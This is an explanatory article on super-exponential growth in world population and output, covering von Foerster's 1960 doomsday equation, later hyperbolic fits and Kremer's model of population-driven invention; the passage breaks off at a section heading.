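# Super-exponential growth in economic history: what the record shows and why it is hard to intuit

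## How steady, accelerating and explosive growth differ

Super-exponential growth is growth whose percentage rate rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. As far as anyone can reconstruct, the world economy has grown this way over most of the last ten thousand years. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives rough dates for this acceleration. Annual growth in world output first exceeded 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise in the rate took some 6,400 years and the next about 500. Yet in the richest countries, income per person has grown at a steady rate of about 2% a year since 1900. Researchers disagree about which record is the better guide to the present century, and much of the disagreement is about the shapes of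 curves.

The central measure is gross world product (GWP), the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. GWP divided by population is income per person. The growth rate of GWP is roughly the sum of the growth rates of population and income per person, so if population grows by 1% a year and income per person by 2%, GWP grows by about 3%. GWP can therefore double without anyone becoming richer, if population doubles. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) points out that until about 1800, growth in GWP was mostly growth in population.

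### Growth rates and doubling times

A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a year. A doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double at its current pace. At 2% a year, 100 becomes 102 after one year and 104.04 after two, since the second year's 2% applies to the larger sum, and it reaches 200 after about 35 years. For a constant rate the exact formula is

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + growth rate),

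where ln is the natural logarithm. For small rates it is close enough to divide 70 by the percentage, a shortcut that goes by the name of the rule of 70. A rate of 0.03% a year means a doubling in about 2,300 years, and 3% means a doubling in about 23.

Gross world product in 2019 was about $74 trillion in 1990 dollars, by Roodman's count twice its 2000 level, which implies average growth of 3.7% a year. The International Monetary Fund puts world growth at 3.5% in 2025 and forecasts 3.1% for 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *IMF upgrades 2026 growth forecast but warns of 'split' outlook* (2026). The economy would double in about 20 years at the 2025 rate and 23 years at the 2026 rate.

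Davidson uses "explosive growth" to mean GWP growth above 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. At 30% a year, the world economy would double in a little over two and a half years. A later review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), tightens the definition by requiring GWP to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, which excludes recoveries. An economy that falls from 100 to 60 in a disaster and then climbs back to 80 has grown by a third since its low point, but it is still smaller than it was before the disaster. Explosive growth need not accelerate, since growth at a constant rate above 30% a year would be explosive but still exponential.

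The word "accelerating" causes much confusion because exponential growth does accelerate in one sense. An economy of 100 that grows by 2% a year adds 2 in its first year. At 200 it adds 4 a year, and at 400 it adds 8. The yearly addition keeps rising while the growth rate stays at 2%. Growth is super-exponential only if the growth rate rises as well. The two are hard to tell apart on an ordinary chart, since both curves look nearly flat for a long time and then rise steeply. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, warns of a related illusion in which an accelerating curve seems to have a slow part and a fast part with a take-off in between, even where one unchanging formula produces the whole curve.

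### One rule for steady and accelerating growth

A single formula covers both cases. Write y for the level of the quantity, whether people or dollars, and let

growth rate = s × y^B.

The number s sets the overall pace, and the scale exponent B sets how strongly the growth rate depends on the level. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a rule of this form to world population. Roodman estimated B at 0.55 for gross world product in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020).

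If B = 0, then y^B equals 1 at every level, and the growth rate is always s. This is exponential growth, with the solution y = y₀ × e^(s × t), where y₀ is the starting level, t is the number of years since the start and e is about 2.718. The growth rate does not depend on size, so if two countries each grow by 2% a year and then merge, the combined country also grows by 2% a year.

With B above zero, size matters, and the merged country grows faster than either half did. Roodman credits von Foerster's group with seeing what this requires: the members of a population must affect one another, for instance by copying each other's innovations. Growth of this kind is hyperbolic. The easiest way to see where it leads is to follow y^(−B), which shrinks as y grows. Its yearly change is −B × y^(−B−1) times the yearly change in y, and the rule makes the yearly change in y equal to s × y^(1+B). The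 powers of y cancel, leaving −s × B, a constant. So y^(−B) falls by the same amount every year. Anything that starts above zero and does that must arrive at zero on a definite date, and when y^(−B) is zero, y is infinite. Solving for y gives

y = (y₀^(−B) − s × B × t)^(−1/B).

The expression in brackets reaches zero at t = y₀^(−B) / (s × B), the date of the finite-time singularity. Equivalently, the number of years left until then is 1 / (B × current growth rate).

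If B = 1 and a quantity y is growing by 0.25% a year, the singularity is 1/0.0025 = 400 years away. The quantity is inversely proportional to the time left, so it doubles whenever that time halves. The first four doublings take 200, 100, 50 and 25 years, and the growth rate climbs from 0.25% to 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 4%. Each doubling uses only half of the remaining time, so there is always time for another, and the infinite sum 200 + 100 + 50 + 25 + ... equals 400 years. After ten doublings, y is 1,024 times its original size and less than five months remain.

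With B = 0.55, growth accelerates more gently. Each doubling reduces the time left before the singularity to 2^(−0.55), or about 68%, of what it was, so each takes about 68% as long as the one before. Starting 400 years before the singularity, the first four doublings take roughly 127, 87, 59 and 40 years, and almost nine years remain after ten doublings. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) stresses that any positive exponent, however small, produces a singularity.

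The rule of 70 overestimates the doubling time when the growth rate is rising. At an initial rate of 0.25% a year, it gives 280 years, but the B = 1 curve doubles in 200 because its growth rate rises along the way. Nielsen concludes that such growth should not be characterised by a doubling time. This is right about the common practice of projecting today's doubling time forward. It would be too strict if it ruled out listing successive doubling times, but Nielsen allows this to show how they change.

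Nobody expects a population or an economy to become infinite. The growth theorist Robert Solow, whom Roodman quotes, joked that it is one thing for a quantity to pass every limit eventually and another for it to "exceed any stated bound before Christmas". Johansen and Sornette treat singularities as mathematical idealisations, which signal that a different pattern of growth must take over near the date. Roodman adds that the equation feeds every gain back into growth instantly, whereas real innovations take time to spread. A calculation that proceeds in steps of finite length yields enormous numbers but never reaches infinity. The formula must therefore fail at some point before the date at which it predicts infinity, but the algebra doesn't show how large the quantity will be by then.

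### Acceleration that never reaches infinity

Growth can also speed up forever without a singularity. In double-exponential growth, the growth rate itself grows exponentially. If the rate starts at 0.24% a year and doubles every 200 years, the quantity doubles once in the first 200 years, twice in the next 200, four times in the 200 after that, and then eight times. After t years, the quantity is y = y₀ × 2^(2^(t/200) − 1), where y₀ is its starting value. It soon becomes absurdly large, but it is finite at every date.

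In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones call a growth explosion "Type I" if growth rates rise without bound but stay finite at every moment, and "Type II" if output becomes infinite in finite time. Their example of Type I is an economy in which machines perform every task. Its growth rate equals a constant plus a term proportional to the level of technology, and since technology grows exponentially, output grows roughly double-exponentially. Their Type II example is the hyperbolic rule with B above zero, which they apply to the production of ideas. Roodman notes that a 1988 model of the distant past by the demographer Ronald Lee, in which population and technology drive each other, also has double-exponential solutions.

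The table compares four curves whose first doubling takes 200 years.

| Years taken by | Exponential (B = 0) | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic, B = 0.55 | Hyperbolic, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 2nd doubling | 200 | 117 | 137 | 100 |
| 3rd doubling | 200 | 83 | 93 | 50 |
| 4th doubling | 200 | 64 | 64 | 25 |
| 5th doubling | 200 | 53 | 44 | 12.5 |
| 10th doubling | 200 | 27 | 6 | 0.4 |
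| All doublings together | no limit | no limit | 631 | 400 |

Over the first four doublings, the double-exponential curve stays close to the hyperbolic curve with B = 0.55, and is even slightly ahead of it. They diverge only later, as the hyperbolic curve approaches infinity in year 631 while the double-exponential curve remains finite at every date. Given the errors in historical data, someone who had observed only those four doublings could not tell which curve growth was following. Evidence that growth has accelerated is therefore much easier to find than evidence of a singularity.

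### Telling the curves apart on a chart

The usual test is to plot the data on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, so $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion are evenly spaced. Exponential growth appears as a straight line whose slope depends on the growth rate. Super-exponential growth curves upward, and Johansen and Sornette treat that curve as the sign of it in both world population and world output. Double-exponential growth also curves upward, so the chart can show that growth is accelerating but not which kind of acceleration it is.

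Accelerating growth can look steady over shorter periods, even when its rate rises from one period to the next. Hüsler and Sornette (2011), in *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth*, fitted exponential and hyperbolic curves, each added to a constant baseline, to the carbon dioxide content of the air. The two curves fitted about equally well for 1850 to 1954, and again for 1959 to 2009, but the exponential curve needed a rate of 0.66% a year in the earlier period and 1.6% in the later one. Over the whole span from 1850 to 2009, the hyperbolic curve fitted better, with squared errors 12% smaller. The comparison is imperfect because the early data come from ice cores and the later data from air samples.

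A chart of the growth rate against the level shows the rule more directly. Exponential growth gives a horizontal line, and hyperbolic growth with B = 1 gives a rising straight line that starts from zero. With logarithmic scales on both axes, every hyperbolic rule gives a straight line with slope B. Double-exponential growth gives a curve on those scales, because each doubling of the level adds a fixed amount to the growth rate (0.24 percentage points in the example above) instead of multiplying it by a fixed factor.

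The drawback is that growth rates are noisy, because each is calculated from the difference between two estimates and is affected by errors in both. Nielsen reports that independent estimates of world population between AD 400 and 1850 lie within 10% of their average, and regards this as exceptionally good. Errors of that size can still make growth look like decline. If a population rose from 100 to 110 in a century, but the first estimate was 10% too high and the second 10% too low, the record would show a fall from 110 to 99.

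Plotting the inverse, 1/y, against time avoids the subtraction. With B = 1, y^(−B) is 1/y, which falls by the same amount every year. In the 400-year example, starting from a level of 1, the inverse is 0.5 after 200 years, 0.25 after 300 and 0.125 after 350. These points lie on a straight line that reaches zero in year 400. Under exponential growth, the inverse flattens out and never reaches zero. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) recommends this method, which physicists commonly use for quantities that approach infinity at a phase transition. The inverted plot takes some getting used to. As Nielsen explains, an upward bend in the line means that growth has slowed, and a downward bend means that it has sped up.

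The inverse chart also has weaknesses. Once a quantity has grown tenfold, all of its later history lies in the bottom tenth of the chart, and Nielsen had to enlarge that part to examine the last two thousand years. The line is also straight only if B = 1. For B = 0.55 one would have to plot y^(−0.55), and so choose the exponent before looking at the data. A common alternative plots the level against the number of years left before the singularity, both on logarithmic scales, which makes hyperbolic growth straight for any B. But the analyst must first choose the date of the singularity. Johansen and Sornette tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 for world population. The fits varied in quality, but all three captured the recent acceleration, so a fairly straight line on such a chart is weak evidence for any particular year.

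## World population and the equation that pointed to November 2026

In 1960, three staff members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois published a formula in *Science* under which the world's population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The actual population on that day was about 8.3 billion. The formula, the best-known hyperbolic curve in the study of growth, had matched two thousand years of population estimates, and it stayed close to the real count for more than thirty years after publication. It makes a good first test of the hyperbolic rule because it gave specific numbers that anyone can now check.

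### Why communication might speed up growth

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) begins with an imaginary population that has unlimited food and no harmful competition. Every member has the same fertility and life span. The birth and death rates are therefore constant, and the population grows exponentially at a rate equal to the birth rate minus the death rate.

Biologists usually assume that crowding lowers a population's growth rate in real environments. If the rate falls in a straight line as numbers rise, the population follows the S-shaped logistic curve, which climbs quickly and then levels off at a ceiling. This curve fits the growth of fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

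The authors doubted that it fits people, because people communicate. Animals that cannot communicate well have to compete, and one animal's gain is mostly another's loss. Creatures that can communicate can form coalitions, and if the links become strong enough, the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition may cope better with hazards and may also improve living conditions, so the growth rate could rise with numbers. The only evidence they gave was the build-up of societies, the growth of cities and the spread of mass communication. They did not specify what passes between people that makes them more productive. Economists later proposed that it was ideas and inventions.

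In their equation the growth rate is proportional to N^(1/k), where N is the population and k is a number to be found from the data. This is the rule growth rate = s × y^B with B = 1/k, and its solution is

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k.

Here K is a constant and t₀ is the date of the singularity, which they called "doomsday". The growth rate in any year is k divided by the number of years left until t₀.

### Twenty-four estimates and a birthday

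For data, von Foerster and colleagues gathered 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, using such sources as the *Encyclopedia Americana* and the *World Almanac*. They discarded figures that seemed to be copies of one another. They then chose the three constants by least squares, the method that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible:

- t₀ = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years
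- k = 0.990, give or take 0.009
- K = 1.79 × 10¹¹, give or take 0.14 × 10¹¹

The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. A k of 0.990 means that B is 1.01, so the growth rate was almost exactly proportional to the number of people. In 1927, a century before the singularity, the formula gives 1.9 billion people growing at 1% a year. In 1977, halfway from then to the singularity, it gives 3.7 billion growing at 2% a year. The paper gives the doubling time as 0.445 of the years remaining, which looks like a slip, since its own general formula gives 0.503.

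They also calculated that Charlemagne, using the formula, would have come within 300 years of the date, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. They claimed to be within about ten years themselves. Run backwards, the formula puts the first solitary human about 200 billion years ago, when astronomers of the time thought the universe was 24 billion years old. They remarked with amusement that the formula's assumption that people communicate loses its meaning so far back.

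The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The arithmetic allows it, because 0.87 of a year falls in the middle of November. But the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen pointed out to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the error of 5.5 years either way stretches from spring 2021 to spring 2032.

The paper's most famous line has the same tone. Pessimists of the day expected famine, and optimists expected technology to keep up with population. Von Foerster and his coauthors sided with the optimists, since technology had kept up for a hundred generations, and concluded that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve: "They will be squeezed to death." In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian Alan MacEachern (2026), who has been through von Foerster's archive, reports that the paper was originally going to say humanity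 would choke.

Their remedy was a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. They thought finding a way to keep population constant mattered more than choosing the level. Since nobody was trying to shorten lives, the mechanism would have to act on births, and in 1960 that meant halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. They listed methods others had suggested, including legislation and heavy taxes on larger families, but did not choose among them. According to TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960), von Foerster considered such taxes comparatively painless. MacEachern finds it unclear from the paper whether von Foerster and his coauthors had birth control or coercion in mind.

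### The formula against the count

The standard population figures come from the United Nations' *World Population Prospects*, whose twenty-eighth edition came out in 2024. The table compares rounded UN estimates with the formula's values.

| Year | Formula (billions) | UN estimate (billions) | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% too low |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 12% too low |
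| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 6% too low |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 12% too high |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | more than three times too high |

For three decades, the formula gave figures that were too low. The demographer Nathan Keyfitz wrote in 1976 that the world was just passing 4 billion (*Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050*, 1977), a number the formula did not reach until about 1980. In 1987, Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (listed in the bibliography in Umpleby, *Papers on World Population*).

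The formula's curve crossed that of actual population around 1993 or 1994, so the formula was most accurate just before it began to fail. Two accounts of when the match ended seem to conflict, but both are about right. Willms wrote in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, while MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter around 1993.

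The growth rate showed the formula failing much earlier than the population total did. In UN estimates, the rate peaked in the mid-1960s at a little over 2% a year and is now about 0.85%. The formula's rate starts at 1.5% in 1960 and can only rise. The two rates met in the 1970s. Keyfitz remarked then that population would reach about 15 billion by 2050 at the current pace, which implies growth of 1.8% a year. By 1993 the formula required 2.9%, nearly double the real rate. Its total still looked right because the actual population was ahead of the formula at first and took some twenty years to fall back to it. *1960* (Alexander 2019) dates the equation's failure to the slowdown of the 1960s, long before it showed in the totals. After that the error grew very quickly, and for 1 January 2026 the formula gives just over 200 billion people.

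### Twelve thousand years of data

The formula also fits newer estimates poorly for the ancient world. For the year 1 it gives about 95 million people, half the 190 million on the curve that Yakovenko fitted to data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He used historical reconstructions from the website Our World in Data and, from 1960 on, annual counts from the World Bank. Estimates for the ancient world are rough, but a factor of two is well outside the 7% scatter reported in 1960. Yakovenko concludes that no single hyperbola fits the whole record.

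He finds that the population grew almost exponentially from 10,000 BCE, when there were some 4.5 million people, to about 3000 BCE. In the text he gives a time constant of 2,800 years, which is the time the population took to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7. That is 0.036% a year, or a doubling roughly every 1,900 years. The abstract has 2,080 years instead, presumably a misprint, since the other constants in the paper agree with 2,800.

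Between 3000 BCE and about 1700 CE growth accelerated mildly. Yakovenko's equation for this period is

growth rate = (1/T) × (1 + N/N_B),

with T still at 2,800 years and N_B at 390 million people. When the population is far below 390 million, the second term hardly counts and growth is nearly exponential. When it is far above, that term dominates and growth becomes hyperbolic with B = 1. The fitted curve passed 390 million in 1191. The same equation with the same constants also covers the earlier period, so the change around 3000 BCE was a gradual bend and not a break. Had this growth continued, the singularity would have come in 3130, and about 800 million people would be alive today.

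There is a real break around 1700, when the data leave the old curve and the number of people added each year roughly quadruples. Yakovenko keeps the form of the equation but has to change both constants, to 593 years and 443 million, which moves the singularity to 2030. From 1800 to 2000, the inverse of the population falls along an almost straight line towards zero in 2030. He therefore confirms the 1960 hyperbola, with a date only four years later, but for three centuries instead of all history.

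He attributes the break to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. As evidence, he shows that between 1700 and 2000 the carbon dioxide in the air rose linearly with population, by 17.7 parts per million for every extra billion people. This strong correlation does not show that fossil fuels caused the faster population growth, because two quantities that both rise steeply over the same three centuries will tend to correlate whether or not one causes the other.

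After 2000 the inverse population bends away from the line and stops heading for zero. To describe this, Yakovenko borrows a device from quantum physics:

N = C / √((2030 − t)² + τ²),

where C is 2.63 × 10¹¹ and τ is 32 years. Long before 2030, τ makes little difference and the curve is the old hyperbola. Close to 2030 it keeps the denominator above zero, so that the population reaches a maximum of 8.23 billion and then declines. The formula is symmetrical, and so the fall mirrors the rise, with 5.8 billion people in 2062 as on the same curve in 1998. No data support that half of the curve yet. His reason for expecting a turn at all is that the timescale of population growth cannot shrink much below a human lifetime, and twice τ is 64 years. This is an argument by analogy with turbulence and similar physical processes, whose regularities break down at small scales, and it does not involve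 anyone's decision to have children.

The physicist Sergei Kapitza had earlier proposed a different ending, in which the yearly addition of people peaks at the singularity date and the total then levels off. Yakovenko rejects this because the yearly addition peaked long before 2030. But a similar objection applies to his own curve, which follows the population totals well but puts the highest growth rate in 1998, at about 1.6% a year. The actual rate peaked more than thirty years earlier and was higher.

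### A peak in 2030 or in the 2080s

The UN expects growth to continue for much longer. Its 2024 projection is for the world's population to rise from 8.2 billion to about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then slip to 10.2 billion by 2100, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024). The UN builds this projection country by country from births, deaths, migration and people's current ages. Worldwide fertility has fallen from 3.3 births per woman in 1990 to 2.3, according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*, a summary of the projection. That is not far above the roughly 2.1 that keeps a population constant in the long run. The UN still projects decades of growth because the large generations already born have not yet had their children. Yakovenko's formula does not include ages, so it cannot represent this delay.

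The latest UN count is already above the peak of 8.23 billion that Yakovenko predicted for 2030. In October 2026 DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, gave that count as around 8.3 billion. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Yakovenko fitted his curve to the World Bank's numbers, which are a little lower, and he warned that it need not match the UN's. But the World Bank counted 8.062 billion people in mid-2023, and with the world adding about 70 million a year, its series would have passed 8.23 billion around the end of 2025. The predicted peak is therefore very probably too low, though the predicted date cannot be checked until the end of the decade.

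Yakovenko allows for a delay of a decade or two, which he regards as tiny on the scale of human history. He also notes that the UN has been revising its forecasts toward his. ThePrint's *Global peak, ageing population & low fertility rates* reports that the UN now puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from 30% a decade earlier. But a peak of 10.3 billion in the 2080s would come more than half a century after his date and exceed the maximum of his curve by two billion people.

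Another pair of physicists, Zaccone and Trachenko, projected quite different futures from much the same population history in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model* (2025). In their model, the growth rate depends exponentially on population. A single constant determines whether more people speed growth up or slow it down, and its best-fitting value switches from positive to negative around 1970. Without the switch, their equation could have reached a singularity as early as 2053. With it, the singularity disappears, but population still climbs to 74 billion in 2260, which they call unsustainable. In a scenario where a crisis limits the Earth to 2 billion people, world population halves by 2064, but that result comes almost entirely from the assumed limit. Fits to past totals do not settle what happens after a turning point. The UN's method has an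 advantage there because it uses information about who is alive and how many children they are having.

### A failed forecast or a provocation

*Science News* announced the paper in November 1960 with the headline *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026*. As the date approached, DeGeurin called the estimate "dead wrong". *Science* returned to the subject with Javier Birchenall's *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark* (2026). According to Rocha's *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), Birchenall credits the 1960 paper with an innovation in modelling and with some successful predictions before it ultimately failed.

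Luis Rocha, who had discussed the paper with von Foerster in person, thinks Birchenall missed the joke. In Rocha's reading, von Foerster never expected a doomsday in 2026. He wanted to show that extrapolating from the past is hopeless for a system that can regulate itself, and to urge people to act on population growth before the planet's limits curbed it.

There is good evidence for part of this. The subtitle of the 1960 paper makes the result conditional, saying that population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown" over two millennia. TIME reported at the time that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population. The title of the three authors' 1962 reply to their critics in *Science*, as Umpleby lists it, distinguishes "projections" from "forecasts".

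But they also wrote that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years, and they expected "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep pace for at least three more generations. Von Foerster defended the paper in public without ever admitting to a joke. MacEachern found that von Foerster wrote a withering reply to one letter and had to revise it hurriedly when the journal told him the letter was a joke.

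Apart from the date, the paper claims that the growth rate of a communicating population rises with its size. The fit to past data supported this claim. Since the mid-1960s, however, the world's population has more than doubled while its growth rate has more than halved, so the claim is false as a general law of population, though it could still describe the centuries before.

Cohen's explanation to Gibbs was that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is slightly unfair, since the paper recommends smaller families. But von Foerster and his colleagues imagined achieving them through a control mechanism that would be extraordinarily difficult to set up, and did not consider that families might shrink without one. In November 1960, within weeks of publication, a housewife in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who was pregnant again in middle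 age, read about the equation in *TIME* and wrote to von Foerster. She argued that overpopulation would soon take care of itself if women could have only the children they wanted. He replied that he agreed with everything she said.

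## Kremer's explanation: more people, more ideas, faster growth

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave von Foerster's 1960 equation the economic explanation it had lacked. Growth theorists already had models in which a larger population invents faster, but they usually dismissed this implication as contrary to the evidence. Kremer argued that the models were right over a long enough period. He combined the idea that more people means faster invention with the much older claim that technology limits population, and derived von Foerster's growth rule from the two.

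### Ideas and inventors

Ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of people can use the same idea at once without using it up. Two farmers cannot use the same plough in different fields at the same time, but both can copy its design, and inventing it takes the same work whether ten people use it or ten million. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something useful, a population twice as large will produce twice as many inventions, and each person can benefit from all of them.

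Kuznets (1960) had already made this argument in *Population Change and Aggregate Output*, published the same year as the doomsday equation. He supposed, for illustration, that 0.05% of any population are geniuses, so a million people include 500 and ten million include 5,000. He expected each genius to achieve more in a larger population, because discoveries in one field help in others and because creative work flourishes in cities. But he called the argument "venturesome". It assumes that the additional people are as well educated and equipped as the rest, and that a smaller population could not make up for its size by training its members more intensively.

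In 1965 the economist Ester Boserup argued instead that people adopt new techniques when the old ones can no longer feed their growing population. Kremer found this hard to reconcile with the fact that incomes and the pace of invention had risen together, since richer people should have felt less pressure to invent. Ronald Lee's 1988 model combined Boserup's effect of population on technology with technology's effect on population. Kremer kept that structure but replaced population pressure with the number of potential inventors. Roodman points out that Kremer's equations, unlike Lee's, lead to a finite-time singularity.

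### Why better technology did not make people rich

The other premise is that people lived in a Malthusian economy, where extra output leads to more people and income per person stays near subsistence. A better plough raises the harvest, and for a time people eat better. More children survive, the population grows, and each worker has less land. Population growth stops once income per person has fallen back to the level at which births and deaths balance, but the population remains larger than it was before the plough.

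A good deal of evidence supports this. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, collects studies of wages over long periods. One puts wages in Athens in 328 BCE at about the level of 15th-century Britain, and another finds that English real wages were almost the same in 1800 as in 1300. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, found that before the industrial era, countries with better technology had denser populations but not significantly higher incomes.

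In Kremer's simple model, population adjusts instantly to technology. In a fuller version it adjusts gradually, so income rises slowly. Higher income eventually lowers birth rates, and population growth stops accelerating.

### The loop in symbols and numbers

Write Y for output, N for population and A for the level of technology. The amount of land is fixed, so it can be left out:

Y = A × N^α.

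The exponent α is between zero and one, so additional workers raise output, but each adds less than the one before. Kremer often sets α at two-thirds. At that value, doubling the population on the same land raises output by only 59%, so income per person falls by 21%.

Income per person is Y/N, or A / N^(1−α). In a Malthusian economy it always returns to a subsistence level, m. Setting A / N^(1−α) equal to m and solving for N gives

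N = (A/m)^(1/(1−α)).

Since m and α are constant, this means that

growth rate of N = growth rate of A / (1 − α).

With α at two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. The premise about inventors supplies the other half of the loop:

growth rate of A = g × N,

where g is each person's research productivity. Substituting this into the previous equation gives

growth rate of N = (g / (1 − α)) × N.

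This is the rule growth rate = s × y^B, where y is population, s is g/(1 − α) and the scale exponent B is 1.

Suppose that 100 million people improve technology by 1% in a century. The population then grows to about 103 million, which brings income back down to subsistence. The next century has 3% more potential inventors, so technology improves by 1.03% and population grows by about 3.1%. The difference is tiny at first, but when the population reaches 200 million, technology is improving by 2% a century and population is growing by 6%. The population takes about 1,700 years to double the first time and a little over 800 the second.

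The equation for A also assumes that the percentage growth of technology depends on population, so the same number of inventors add more to an advanced technology than to a primitive one. In an example from Korotayev's *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution*, population grows from 10 million to 100 million. Ten times as many inventors then build on a technology that can support ten times as many people, so they add a hundred times as much to technology each year.

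The economist Charles Jones thought this strength of feedback arbitrary. Earlier discoveries might help later ones less than that, or even make them harder. Kremer therefore also used a more general equation:

yearly addition to A = g × N^ψ × A^φ.

Here ψ measures how strongly research output depends on the number of people, and φ how strongly it depends on existing technology. Both equal 1 in the simple model. The scale exponent becomes

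B = ψ − (1 − α)(1 − φ).

If earlier discoveries make no difference, φ is zero. With ψ still at 1, B equals α, or about two-thirds. Population growth still accelerates, but less sharply, so the explanation does not depend on B being exactly 1.

### A million years of population estimates

Kremer tested the prediction on estimates of world population that run from 125,000 people a million years ago to 5.3 billion in 1990. He calculated the average annual growth rate between successive estimates, 37 rates in all, and fitted a line relating them to population at the start of each interval. Annual growth rose by 0.52 percentage points for every additional billion people, with a standard error of 0.03. The line would have been flat if technology had advanced independently of population. It also passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the simple model requires. For 1800, when there were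 about 900 million people, the line gives growth of 0.47% a year, while actual growth over the next half-century was 0.58%.

Such a line could fit just because population and growth were both far higher in the industrial era than before. Kremer replied with average growth rates over long periods before then. Population grew by less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BCE, by 0.037% from then until the year 1, and by 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. If the early figures are roughly right, some acceleration happened before the industrial era.

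Kremer fitted a curve to estimate the scale exponent instead of assuming it was 1. He gave more weight to averages over long intervals because they contain less noise. He estimated an exponent of 1.03 for the full period and 1.22 for data up to 1960, before falling birth rates slowed growth. Roodman quotes the second figure. Without the weights, the estimates were 1.43 and 0.91, respectively. Kremer advised treating all four estimates with caution, which their spread justifies, but all are well above zero, the value for exponential growth.

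It is harder to tell whether population caused the growth rate to rise or merely rose alongside it. Kremer found that the calendar year predicted growth poorly. But a variable that grows exponentially with time, at a suitably chosen rate, could displace population from the regression, so the regression does not rule out double-exponential growth. Kremer answered that few obvious economic variables had grown exponentially throughout the period.

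He also considered whether existing technology might speed up further progress regardless of population size. To match the population record, φ would then have to be about 4, and each doubling of technology would make its growth rate eight times as high. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War without any such increase in its growth rate. This is a strong argument against that alternative, though it doesn't rule out a series of separate historical causes.

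Kremer argued that random errors in the data would weaken his result. If a population estimate is too low, growth up to the next estimate looks too fast, which makes small populations seem to grow quickly. Non-random errors are more worrying, and the researcher Ben Garfinkel later challenged the early figures. Roodman objects to Kremer's statistical method, which treats each interval's error separately even though a plague or a good century changes the population and hence all later growth. Roodman's own estimates are designed to avoid this flaw.

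### Five regions separated by the sea

Kremer treated the end of the last ice age as a rough natural experiment, since a single world history cannot show what would have happened with fewer people. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the sea and flooded the land bridges that had connected the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. Contact between these regions nearly ceased. If they started with similar technology and population densities, the larger regions had more inventors, and their technology should have advanced faster.

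The table gives Kremer's figures for about 1500, just after Columbus restored contact. For Flinders Island it uses the area in his text, about 680 square kilometres, because the area in his own table is ten times as large, apparently by mistake.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People (millions) | People per km² | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | The most advanced, with ocean-going ships |
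| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | Farming, cities and elaborate calendars |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | Hunting and gathering, with boomerangs and spear-throwers |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.0012–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | Hunting and gathering, without those tools |
| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | 0 | 0 | No surviving inhabitants |

The four regions rank in the same order by technology as by size. Four regions can be ranked in 24 ways, so the chance of a perfect match is 1 in 24 if size makes no difference. Adding Flinders Island, whose population died out some 4,000 years after the sea isolated it, lowers the chance to 1 in 120.

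These odds overstate the strength of the evidence because they account for coincidence but not for the other advantages of large landmasses, which usually have more varied climates and more plants and animals that people can domesticate. Five cases are too few to separate the effects of those advantages from the effect of having more inventors. The people of Flinders Island might also have died out after a few bad years, whatever their rate of invention.

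The population densities fit the theory less well than the technology levels do. Tasmania's range overlaps Australia's figure, though Kremer points out that more than half of Australia is inhospitable desert. He also tried to predict the densities, starting every region at 0.03 people per square kilometre in 10,000 BCE and making the feedback loop just strong enough to produce the Old World's density of 4.85. This required a loop six times as strong as in the regression. The predictions for Australia and Tasmania were about right, at 0.034 and 0.031. The prediction for the Americas was 0.056, less than a sixth of the estimated density, which is itself at the low end of the available estimates. A larger starting population and a separate region for sub-Saharan Africa would raise the American figure to about 0.2. The test therefore supports the direction of the effect much better than its size.

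### More islands and a dispute about Tasmania

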